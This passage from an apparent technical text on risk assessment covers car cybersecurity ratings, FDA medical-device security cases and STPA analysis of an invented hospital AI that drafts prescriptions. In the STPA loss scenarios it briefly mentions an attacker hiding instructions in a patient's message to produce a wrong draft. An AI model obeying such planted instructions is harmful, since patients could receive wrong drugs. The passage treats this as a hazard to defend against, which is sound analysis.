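Most manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply with the regulation, but neither the regulation nor the standard prescribes a particular method for rating risks. Fowler and Maple expect methods to differ between manufacturers and their suppliers. If so, a rating of 3 may mean different things at different companies.

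### Are the ratings subjective?

Competent people disagree about these ratings even within one team. When Becker and colleagues rated unintended acceleration at high speed in heavy traffic, they agreed on severity and exposure, but one analyst rated controllability C2 and another C3, and they never settled the difference. Because the integrity level depends on the sum of the three ratings, a one-point disagreement can raise or lower it by one level.

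One way to make ratings more consistent is to write more detailed rules. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017) reports that a set of rules for ISO 26262 ratings reduced the variation between assessors. However, the rules have to be exhaustive or very well explained, because any room for interpretation brings the variation back.

A bigger problem with the attack ratings is that the choice of method can decide the result. The simplest of the standard's three example methods is based only on where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network rates high, and one that needs physical access rates very low. With this method, the remote braking attack has a risk value of 5 from the start. With the points method, which is also in the standard, it has a value of 2 until someone publishes it.

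The third method borrows a formula from CVSS, a widely used scoring system for software weaknesses, and it rates every attack that requires physical access as very low. Breier and Hou calculate that such an attack can score at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Extracting a key that opens a whole fleet therefore gets the same rating whether the key sits behind an open debugging port or inside a specially tested security chip. The points method can rate these two cases differently, but its results vary a great deal. One attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check on a software update, received each of the four possible ratings, depending on whether the method was already known and who had access to the car.

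An engineer who rates a hardware attack as very hard is claiming that the part can resist it, often without anyone having tested this. Breier and Hou propose giving the part no credit for resistance until there is evidence, and requiring test results in the most serious cases. This would remove much of the guesswork, but they accept that nobody can afford to test every component against every physical attack.

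Practitioners have also complained that different groups interpret the window of opportunity differently. Lautenbach and colleagues split it into two simpler questions, how close the attacker must get and how long the target is exposed. That should shorten the arguments. But in their risk matrix, a severe impact with very low feasibility scores 3, compared with 2 in the standard's example. By their rule of thumb, the manufacturer can usually accept a risk scored 2, while a 3 needs attention.

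Bühl considers the impact rating the most subjective step. When people disagree about feasibility, they can find out which of the five factors they rate differently, but disagreements about consequences usually persist. He recommends a shared catalogue in which a company rates each type of damage once and reuses the rating in every project. He sells software that supports such catalogues, but he claims only that they make ratings consistent, not objective.

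Fowler and Maple accept rough ratings as long as they help a manufacturer decide how seriously and how quickly to deal with a weakness. A one-point disagreement is reasonable by that standard, but the ratings are hard to defend when the same attack can score 2 or 5.

### Beyond the single vehicle

The standard's analysis also looks at one vehicle at a time. Jayaratne and colleagues simulated what happens when a hacked car makes an emergency stop on a busy 70 mph motorway. In the simulation, the stop caused a pile-up involving the car and six vehicles behind it. Injuries were rated S3 in two of the seven vehicles, S2 in four and S1 in one.

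Those severity figures, which depend on how much each vehicle's speed changes in the crash, look too high. The first car behind hit the stationary one at 92 km/h. By the study's own formula, the two changes in speed must add up to 92 km/h, or 46 km/h each if the cars weigh the same, but the results list 92 km/h for both. With a change of 46 km/h, both cars would rate only S1. S3 is still a sensible worst case, because a heavy lorry hitting a stationary car at 92 km/h would change the car's speed by nearly that much. The pile-up still shows how one hacked car can injure people in several others.

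A second simulation used real traffic data from a stretch of London's M25 motorway with four lanes in each direction. Average speed over the 3 km before the blockage fell by 3% when a remotely disabled car blocked one lane, and by 56% when disabled cars blocked three. Analysis of each car by itself would not reveal this effect, because the damage depends on how many cars the attacker can stop in the same place.

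Fowler and Maple propose counting the vehicles that an attack could reach. Using British registration figures for 2021, they rate an attack's impact as severe if it could affect at least a million vehicles, and as negligible if it could affect fewer than 25,000. The impact would be severe for a weakness in the Ford Fiesta, with about 1.5 million on British roads, and negligible for one in the Tesla Model X, with 6,104. They add that the safety rating could still raise the risk. The safety rating would need to do so for the Model X, because 6,104 cars braking at once could kill many people.

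ISO/SAE 21434 already lets manufacturers account for such effects by adding other affected parties and other kinds of damage to the analysis, but it doesn't require them to. Bühl warns that if one analyst counts only road users and another also counts a fleet operator's losses, their results aren't comparable, even though each analysis looks consistent by itself.

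## How medical device makers manage security as patient safety

A medical device maker may leave patients exposed to an otherwise unacceptable risk if the treatment does enough good. For example, surgeons implant pacemakers that they know can fail, because the patient's own heart is even less reliable. Aviation's process has no such step, so the benefits of flying cannot justify approving an airliner that misses the one-in-a-billion limit.

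### Risk and benefit under ISO 14971

Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer starts with the device's intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, can foresee that a tired wearer will enter the same dose twice.

The next step is to identify hazards, which ISO 14971 and the general ISO/IEC guide both define as potential sources of harm. Here the hazard is too much insulin. A *hazardous situation* is one that exposes somebody to the hazard, such as a pump delivering an overdose while its wearer sleeps. The harm is dangerously low blood sugar, which can kill.

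This distinction lets engineers split the probability in two. Suppose a software fault gives each wearer a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overdose in any year, and one overdose in ten causes serious injury because an alarm usually wakes the wearer. The yearly chance of injury is

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

An attacker makes the first figure impossible to estimate, and can raise the second by silencing the alarm.

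Manufacturers reduce risks in the usual order, starting with safer design. They must also check that a protective measure does not create new risks. For example, a password on the pump would keep strangers out but might delay a paramedic.

ISO 14971 has no table of acceptable probabilities like the FAA's, so each manufacturer sets its own criteria. If a residual risk doesn't meet them and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer can still accept it by showing that the medical benefit is greater. A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury would rule out a thermometer, but might be acceptable in an implant that prevents sudden death. Accepting such a risk is easier to defend because the person exposed to it is usually the one who benefits. The manufacturer then judges all the residual risks together. Clinical trials can provide evidence of the benefit and many of the risks, but not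 of the chance of an attack.

### Security as a condition of sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued security guidance for new medical devices in 2014, but its guidance is not binding. In December 2022, Congress made security a legal requirement by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since 29 March 2023, the section has covered applications to market "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. In the current version of its guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly and counts even a USB port that technicians use only for servicing.

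Applicants must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The plan must cover *coordinated disclosure*, in which the manufacturer and whoever found a vulnerability agree on how and when to make it public. Applicants also need processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure. They must provide patches on a regular cycle, and sooner for critical vulnerabilities.

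The last requirement is a *software bill of materials*, a list of the software components in the device, including those from outside suppliers. The FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of vulnerabilities in common third-party components that raised safety concerns about a broad range of devices. With a machine-readable list, a manufacturer or hospital can search for the affected component instead of investigating every model. The FDA also asks manufacturers how well each component's supplier still supports it and when support will end. The list shows only that a component is present, so someone still has to work out whether an attacker could reach it in that device.

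The FDA recommends a security risk assessment separate from the safety assessment under ISO 14971, with a method for passing results from one to the other. Like aviation regulators, it does not think anyone can calculate how likely an attack is from past data, so manufacturers rate *exploitability*, meaning how readily someone could use a security weakness. Like makers of aircraft and cars, they should expect attacks to become easier over the device's life.

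The FDA also recommends that device makers assume hospital networks are hostile and that an adversary can alter, block and replay messages, whereas European aviation rules let an aircraft maker assume that the airline locks its server room. The FDA's assumption is more cautious, and probably more realistic for a product that thousands of hospitals will connect in different ways.

Weak security can now keep a device off the market. In the *510(k)* process, a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect it against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not provide adequate test data, the FDA would probably refuse clearance, because nurses depend on accurate alarms.

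The European Union's requirement is shorter. Its Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and introduced more rigorous monitoring of devices after sale (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*). Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, with information security as part of risk management. They must also specify the minimum IT security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation also legally requires them to weigh risk against patient benefit. But it does not mention a software bill of materials or a patching cycle, and leaves such details to non-binding guidance. An independent certification body checks compliance for most devices above the lowest risk level, whereas in the US the FDA does this itself.

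### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) explains how manufacturers should handle security weaknesses found after sale. The manufacturer rates each weakness for exploitability and for how severely its exploitation could harm patients. For exploitability, the FDA suggests a scoring system such as CVSS, which carmakers also use. For severity, it offers five grades based on ISO 14971, from negligible (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death).

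When data are missing, device makers have traditionally assumed a reasonable worst case or set the probability of harm to one. FDA accepts both approaches but prefers that manufacturers score exploitability. If a manufacturer treated every attack as certain, it could rank weaknesses only by severity, not by how easy they are to exploit.

The manufacturer must then classify the risk as *controlled* if the residual risk of patient harm is acceptable, or *uncontrolled* if it is not. The FDA gives the example of two devices that each have an unused communication port left open. On one, the design prevents anyone from loading software remotely, so an attacker would need physical access, and the risk is controlled. On the other, nothing stops an attacker from loading unauthorised software that could compromise the device's safety, so the risk is uncontrolled.

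The theft of medical records does not count as patient harm under this guidance. A weakness that lets an intruder read a database but not change it is therefore a controlled risk, though the manufacturer may still have duties under privacy law.

A manufacturer can fix a controlled risk with a routine update, and generally does not have to report it separately to the FDA. Makers of the highest-risk devices include it in their annual report. An uncontrolled risk requires a fix as quickly as possible and a report to the FDA. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce that reporting rule if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

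1. It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the weakness.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the weakness, it tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan to fix the problem.
3. Within 60 days, it tests and distributes a fix that makes the residual risk acceptable.
4. It takes an active part in an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices, and gives that organisation its customer notices.

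The 30 and 60 days are therefore conditions for leniency. A manufacturer that needs 90 days has to report the problem but has not missed a legal deadline. If it leaves an uncontrolled risk unfixed, the device may violate the Act. Section 524B now requires patches for critical vulnerabilities in cyber devices "as soon as possible", and it also doesn't set a number of days.

This arrangement rewards manufacturers for acting quickly and sharing what they know. It also gives them a reason to call a risk controlled, because they make that decision themselves and it spares them the report. (Separate rules cover reports of actual deaths and serious injuries.)

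### A pacemaker update with its own risks

In August 2016, Muddy Waters, a short-selling firm that profits when a company's share price falls, published a report on weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It did not coordinate the disclosure with St. Jude, which disputed the claims and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Abbott later bought St. Jude and released a correction for the pacemakers on 29 August 2017.

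The FDA classed the correction as a recall, although nobody had to return a pacemaker. Its notice, which BioSpace reprinted as *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), covered 465,000 devices implanted in the United States. According to IT Pro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*, the total was about 750,000.

An attacker near the patient could have bypassed the pacemaker's authentication and sent it commands, or repeatedly woken its radio to run down the battery. In *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), ICS-CERT, a US government cybersecurity team that later became part of CISA, judged that this would take a highly skilled attacker. Researchers had demonstrated the attack in public but not released the code.

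ICS-CERT gave the authentication weakness a CVSS score of 7.5 out of 10 and the battery weakness only 5.3. CVSS measures effects on a device's data and availability, not what happens to a person whose pacemaker stops. That is a good reason to rate patient harm separately, as the FDA recommends.

Patients had to visit a clinic for the update. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The notice listed how often St. Jude's earlier updates had gone wrong. The last column below shows how many failures to expect at those rates if all 465,000 American patients had the update.

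| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker reverts to its old software | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Pacemaker loses its current settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Each patient faced roughly a 3 in 100,000 chance that the update would disable the pacemaker. Assuming a disabling attack would be equally harmful, the update was worth having only if such an attack was more likely than that over the pacemaker's remaining life. Nobody knew how likely such an attack was, and there were no known reports of harm from the security weaknesses.

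The FDA and Abbott advised against replacing the pacemakers, and asked doctors to discuss the update with patients at the next regular visit. For patients who depended on constant pacing, they suggested updating in a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement device available. If the pacemaker failed, this precaution would make the patient much less likely to die.

Most patients went without the update. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* describes one study in which about a quarter of 10,854 patients chose to have it, and a Canadian study in which only about six of 155 (3.9%) did. Younger patients and those with newer implants were more likely to accept, which makes sense because they would be exposed to the risk for longer.

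*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* reports no pacing failures in what is apparently the larger study. That is reassuring, but about 2,700 updates are too few to test the quoted rate, since the expected number of complete failures at that rate is only 0.08.

Refusing the update was reasonable. Bryce Alexander and colleagues, the doctors whose review Cardiovascular Business summarises, think hackers could harm patients through such implants only in very narrow circumstances. But most of the pacemakers still had the weakness at the time of these studies, even though the manufacturer had supplied a tested fix.

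### Insulin pumps that could not be patched

On 27 June 2019, Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 insulin pumps and many of its MiniMed Paradigm models. As the FDA explained in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), someone nearby could connect to a pump wirelessly and make it deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update the pumps to fix this, so it offered patients alternative pumps.

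The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that an estimated 4,000 US patients used the pumps. This figure included only patients Medtronic had identified. The company was still working with distributors to find others, according to Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps*.

Weighing the benefits was simpler than for the pacemakers because a patient can change an external pump without surgery, and a newer model provides the same treatment with better security. The FDA therefore recommended replacement, although it knew of no injuries. It advised patients waiting for a new pump to keep the old one within their control, avoid sharing its serial number, watch their blood sugar closely and cancel any dose they had not intended. The last two measures may fail if an attack happens while the patient is asleep.

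### Patient monitors with a back door

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. On 30 January 2025, the FDA warned in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) that unauthorised people could take control of it. The monitor also had a *back door*, a hidden function that bypasses security controls, and sent patient data to an outside address once connected to the internet. The data transfer alone would not count as patient harm under the FDA's 2016 guidance. But CISA pointed out in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to the vital signs on its screen.

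This attack was much easier than the one on the pacemakers. In *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* (2025), CISA gave the most serious weakness a score of 9.8 because an attacker could easily exploit it over a network. Someone could also attack every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once, a danger that a doctor thinking about one patient might easily overlook. Neither agency knew of any actual attacks.

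Neither agency's notice says how many monitors are in use. Counting them would be difficult because resellers sell the same monitor under other names, such as the Epsimed MN-120.

There was no patch at first, so the FDA told hospitals to stop using any monitor that relied on remote monitoring, and to disconnect the others from networks and use them only at the bedside. On 2 July 2025, 153 days after the warning, the FDA announced a patch that removes the monitor's networking functions. This deals with the weakness, but a hospital that bought the monitors to watch several patients from one desk can no longer use them that way.

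RegDataLab's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd*, a profile based on FDA data, lists the recall as Class II. The FDA uses this middle class when a product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or when serious harm is unlikely. The weakness that led to the recall had a near-maximum CVSS score. The two ratings are compatible because CVSS rates the danger to the monitor, and a nurse who checks the patient may notice that the screen is wrong.

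### Old devices and divided duties

Hospitals keep equipment for a long time. The CMS8000 came on the market around 2005, according to Englert, so the design was about 20 years old when the warnings appeared. Section 524B does little for older devices, because its requirements apply when a manufacturer submits an application. A device that the FDA cleared before March 2023 can stay in use without a software bill of materials or a patching plan, unless the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new application. The 2016 guidance covers older devices, but it only makes recommendations.

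Software suppliers may also stop supporting a component years before the device wears out. FDA suggests that manufacturers arrange access to the supplier's source code, for instance by having a third party hold a copy. It also wants them to plan how they will update or replace a component that loses support.

Once a manufacturer stops supporting a device, it may no longer be able to provide patches. The FDA then expects it to follow a previously announced process for transferring the risk to users, and to warn them that the risk will grow. The agency recognises that this transfer makes sense only if users can take on the work, and recommends usability tests to check that they can. A patient using an old monitor at home, for example, probably cannot isolate it on a separate network, as a large hospital may be able to.

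Some old devices can be made safer by disabling a function. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA safety notices, describes Abbott defibrillators that could not accept a 2018 update. Doctors could switch off radio communication on these devices. Like the Contec patch, this blocks attackers but also prevents everyone else from using the connection.

Manufacturers often cannot install a fix themselves. Abbott wrote the pacemaker update, but a doctor had to recommend it and the patient had to agree. For the Contec monitors, hospital staff had to find every unit, including those sold under other brand names, then ask the company for the patch and install it. Under the 2016 guidance, manufacturers should follow up with users as needed, but the 60-day condition applies to distributing the fix, which is the part they control.

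Aviation regulators can impose requirements on aircraft owners as well as manufacturers. Owners of the Bombardier jets had to fit locks to the network ports by a fixed date or stop flying them. A similar order would be wrong for a pacemaker, because the patient bears the risk of the update. It would be easier to justify for a hospital monitor, because the hospital makes the decision and the patient may never hear of the security flaw. The FDA's Contec notice advised hospitals to disconnect the monitors but set no deadline.

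## Hazard analysis of a deployed AI system

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices work from a list of hazards, and a hazard missing from the list gets no rating and no protective measure. Engineers draw up the list in different ways. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through a system part by part. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, they look for unsafe commands and missing feedback. The hospital assistant, the invented system that drafts prescription renewals, is simple enough to analyze with all three methods.

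### The parts of the hospital assistant

A patient sends a message through the hospital's website asking for more of a medicine. The hospital's software gathers the message, the patient's medication list, allergies and recent test results, and gives them to a language model along with written instructions. The model returns a draft prescription that lists the drug, dose, quantity and number of refills. The draft goes into a queue, where a clinician approves, edits or rejects it. If the clinician approves it, the software sends it to a pharmacy, and a pharmacist checks it before handing over the medicine.

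Other people affect the outcome without seeing individual drafts. Hospital managers decide which drugs the assistant covers and how many drafts a clinician should clear in an hour. A software supplier writes the model's instructions and designs the approval screen. The developer trains the model and occasionally replaces it with a new version.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

This analysis starts with a list of parts and what each one should do. For every part, engineers write down how it could fail and what the failure would do to the rest of the system. They end up with a table of failures and measures against them. A short version for the hospital assistant might look like this:

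| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list | It lacks a dose change made at another hospital | The draft repeats the old dose | Ask the patient to confirm the current dose |
| Record-gathering software | It attaches another patient's test results | The draft suits the wrong person | Match name and date of birth before drafting |
| Language model | It misreads an obsolete brand name | The draft names the wrong drug | Compare the draft with the medication list |
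| Approval screen | It cuts off a long dosing instruction | The clinician approves a dose without seeing all of it | Block approval until the full text has appeared |
| Link to the pharmacy | It sends a prescription twice | The patient gets a double supply | Number each prescription |

All of these failures are worth fixing, and a small team could list them in an afternoon. To decide which to fix first, engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Suppose the wrong drug scores 9 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection. In a clinic where patients hardly ever use the old brand name, frequency might score 2, which gives 9 × 5 × 2 = 90. In the clinic whose older patients use it every day, the same model flaw might score 9 for frequency, which gives 405.

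The model's row is also less specific than the others. A duplicate prescription is a single fault, but a language model can name the wrong drug for many reasons. An analyst can fill in the row without knowing which messages would cause the error.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose. Engineers identify what could directly cause it and whether any one cause would be enough or several would have to occur together. They then do the same for each cause until they reach events whose frequency they know or can estimate. The finished tree shows which combinations of these events lead to the unwanted event and, if the estimates are good, how likely it is.

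For the hospital assistant, three things must coincide. The draft must be wrong, the clinician must miss the error, and so must the pharmacist. If one draft in 200 is wrong, the clinician misses one error in 20 and the pharmacist one in ten, the chance that a renewal goes wrong is

1/200 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/40,000.

At 100,000 renewals a year, two or three patients would get a wrong prescription. Fault trees are good at revealing such combinations of failures, which engineers can easily overlook when they study one part at a time. However, multiplying the failure probabilities assumes that the clinician's attention does not depend on how good the drafts are.

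### STPA and the parts that work as designed

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, published STPA in a 2011 book. According to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, STPA's main premise is that reliable parts can still interact in ways that cause an accident. Analysts therefore look at who or what gives commands, what those commands control, and what information comes back.

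Google had an outage of this kind in 2021, which its engineers describe in a 2024 article published by USENIX, a computing association. One of Google's programs reduces the computing resources reserved for any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program worked as designed, but it received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a much smaller share. As a precaution, the system held the change for several weeks to give people time to object, but it did not notify anyone that the change was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a major outage.

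#### Step 1: losses and hazards

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. For the hospital assistant, these are injury from a wrong drug or dose and injury from going without a needed drug. They then list the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- A wrong draft is in the approval queue and looks routine.
- A patient has a valid prescription for the wrong drug or dose.
- A patient is about to run out of a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and no renewal is on the way.

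Turning each hazard round gives a rule that the system must satisfy, such as "a wrong draft must not look routine".

#### Step 2: the control structure

Next, analysts draw a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. A table can hold the same information.

| Who or what gives the command | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Replace the model with a new version | Test results; complaints that hospitals pass on |
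| Hospital managers | Set the number of drafts to clear per hour | Length of the queue; share of drafts approved unchanged |
| Clinician | Approve, edit or reject a draft | Occasional queries from pharmacists; test results weeks later |
| Language model | Put a draft in the queue | None within the same task |

The last column already shows that the people who approve drafts seldom find out whether they were right.

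#### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways. It may be missing, wrong in the circumstances, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or in force for too long or too short a time. Analysts check every command for all four. Here are the results for two of them:

| | The model puts a draft in the queue | The clinician approves a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No draft appears for a patient who is running out of epilepsy medicine | The clinician leaves that patient's correct draft unapproved |
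| Given wrongly | The draft has a dose that a kidney specialist has since halved | The clinician approves the old dose |
| Wrong time or order | The draft appears before a blood test that could change the dose | The clinician approves it before the result arrives |
| Wrong duration | The draft allows a year of refills for a drug that needs a check every three months | The approval stays valid after treatment should have ended |

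The failure mode table had no entry for a missing draft. An analyst could have added one, but that method doesn't require it. In STPA, "not given" is one of the four cases to check for every command.

#### Step 4: loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about and how a safe command could fail to take effect. A clinician might approve the old kidney dose because the screen doesn't show the specialist's letter, or might reject a draft that the software then sends anyway. An attacker could also cause a wrong draft by hiding instructions in a patient's message.

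In another scenario, the clinician approves the draft without reading it, because nearly every draft so far has been right and there are 40 more in the queue. The clinician sees the queue get shorter after each approval, but finds out about a mistake only if a pharmacist calls or a patient falls ill. The managers see that clinicians approve almost every draft unchanged and take this as evidence that the assistant is accurate, but the approval rate would be much the same if nobody were reading the drafts.

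No component fails in this scenario. The model makes no more errors than expected, and the screen and the link to the pharmacy both work. An engineer could add "clinician misses an error" to the failure mode table, but would probably treat it as a lapse with a fixed frequency and recommend more training. The STPA diagram shows why the lapses become more common, which helps identify other remedies. For example, the hospital could put deliberately wrong drafts in the queue, withdraw each one after the clinician's decision, and tell the clinician which ones they mistakenly approved.

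The fault tree figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the developer releases a new model that gets only one draft in 1,000 wrong instead of one in 200. A clinician who handles 50 drafts a day used to come across an error about every four days, and now does so about once in 20 working days. If the clinician stops reading as a result, the chance that a renewal goes wrong becomes

1/1,000 × 1 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

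The model makes a fifth as many errors, but four times as many errors reach patients. These numbers are invented, and real clinicians may stay more alert than in this example, but a test of the model alone would show only the drop in errors.

### Khlaaf's objections to borrowed methods

Khlaaf warned about this kind of borrowing in a paper written in March 2023 and posted as a preprint in June 2026. She argues that failure mode analysis and fault trees do not suit trained models, because engineers developed them for random failures with measurable rates, whereas a model's failures are systematic. A search for defective parts also misses failures that arise only from the behaviour of the whole system. Khlaaf suspects that the term "software FMEA" has misled AI researchers, because engineers typically use that technique on low-level programmable controllers.

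Another objection concerns *alignment*, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf considers this a design requirement, a statement of what the system is meant to do. Safety engineers ask what harm the system could do while meeting its requirements. She gives the example of a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this every time and still cause crashes, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if another road user would then have to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

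The hospital assistant, likewise, can perfectly perform its task of renewing whatever the patient takes now, even if the patient's kidneys no longer tolerate the dose. Khlaaf argues that good intentions do not remove the need for a risk assessment, because a complex system can cause harm that nobody foresaw. She seems right, since even a well-aligned assistant that tries to avoid hurting the patient could renew the dose if the kidney result is missing from the record.

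Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each use, so she proposes first defining the system's operating limits, including the application, the people involved and the connections to other software. The definition also covers the role of any human in the loop, and the roles she lists include correcting errors, being accountable for the outcome, and being a "warm body". A hospital that says only that "a clinician approves every draft" has not specified which role the clinician has. A clinician who was correcting errors but no longer reads the drafts has become a warm body.

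### Safety methods applied to machine learning

Other researchers think the older methods can be adapted. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from the research organisation SaferAI argues that fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA can help trace how an AI system might cause harm. The team also wants developers to put numbers on each step, using structured expert judgement where data are lacking. It notes that a model's score on a capability test is only an input to a risk estimate, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how.

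An example from carmaking supports the use of trees of causes to analyse hazards. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) considered what happens if a car's perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable for hands-free driving. Under ISO 26262, they rated this hazard below level A because the driver remains responsible for the car. But under ISO 21448, which covers performance limits, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. They then used a tree of causes to trace the hazard back to a problem in what the model had learned.

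The tree was useful even without failure rates because it connected a hazard to a training problem that engineers could then test for. The example is only illustrative, though, because Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that the remaining risk was too high without measuring it.

Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues have studied how such methods fit into AI development. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), they interviewed 30 industry practitioners about their first reactions to failure mode analysis and STPA. The practitioners thought the methods could bring some order to an inconsistent process, but expected trouble fitting them into a fast-moving industry. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the researchers applied both methods to the development of a text-to-image product. Each method identified plausible social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, many of them in the interactions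 between models, users and development teams. Neither study tested whether using the methods made a product less harmful.

Khlaaf's first objection therefore holds only in part. Multiplying failure rates makes little sense for a trained model, but an engineer can still use component methods to ask how each part around the model could fail. Khlaaf partly accepts this, since she recommends using component methods within a broader analysis and adding techniques such as STPA.

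### How well STPA works in practice

The most detailed figures on effort come from Falzone and Thomas's 2021 pilot study of the reliability of an online service at Google. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is little work for the benefit if the estimate is true, but the estimate was made in hindsight by people who knew about the incidents, and one of them, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook. The incidents also concerned service reliability, not injuries.

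Google has since expanded the programme. It began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40. The USENIX article reports that by 2024 Google's engineers had found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. The article does not report how many of these scenarios would ever have happened.

Aviation offers a better comparison. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial in which about 20 FAA specialists, together with experts from EASA, ICAO, NASA and the Brazilian regulator, applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already been through the standard safety assessment. The organisers then revealed problems found in service that neither the participants nor the original teams had known about. The participants had found real flaws that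 the original teams had missed. Most also thought STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after automatic controls repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The study's design is better than an opinion survey because it compared the analyses with problems that had occurred. But the findings come from the participants' own evaluations, the projects were small, and the handbook's co-author was again the lead author. A second team would probably find something new in any system, whatever method it used. An independent trial that gave two equally experienced teams the same system and different methods would be more convincing.

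STPA can also produce disappointing results. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project that spent several years applying it to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project did not produce what was expected. Auditors had to advise whether to continue, change course or pause, and they used a worksheet based on SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that sets out the steps and results of an STPA.

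Experts also disagree about how much training people need. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a pilot project within a few weeks. Thomas and Van Houdt want every team to have a facilitator, typically with years of experience on large projects. AI companies have few such people. Aviation has more, and it is adding STPA to its existing methods instead of replacing them. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (John Thomas, 2025) presents guidance for using STPA alongside the standard assessments of civil aircraft.

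According to Mylius, the safety policies of leading AI companies as of 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of finding hazards. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might find the same causes as STPA.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA generates a lot of paperwork. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that if each command can be unsafe in four ways, a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and, with four kinds of scenario for each, 320 scenarios to consider. Several research groups have therefore asked language models to write the entries.

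Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two early studies with poor results. Fewer than half of the model's outputs were correct in one, and about half were in the other. In their own system, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a picture of the control diagram along with the losses and hazards, and asked for 50 entries at a time. An engineer then discarded the bad ones. They report high accuracy, but they took their test case from the STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training. They also counted how many entries were valid but not how many important ones were missing, although a missing entry is more dangerous than an invalid one.

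Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, try to prevent omissions with software that creates a blank entry for each way each command could be unsafe. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, this method listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, a language model also draws up the control structure, so if it leaves out the pharmacist, the software creates no blank entries for the pharmacist's commands.

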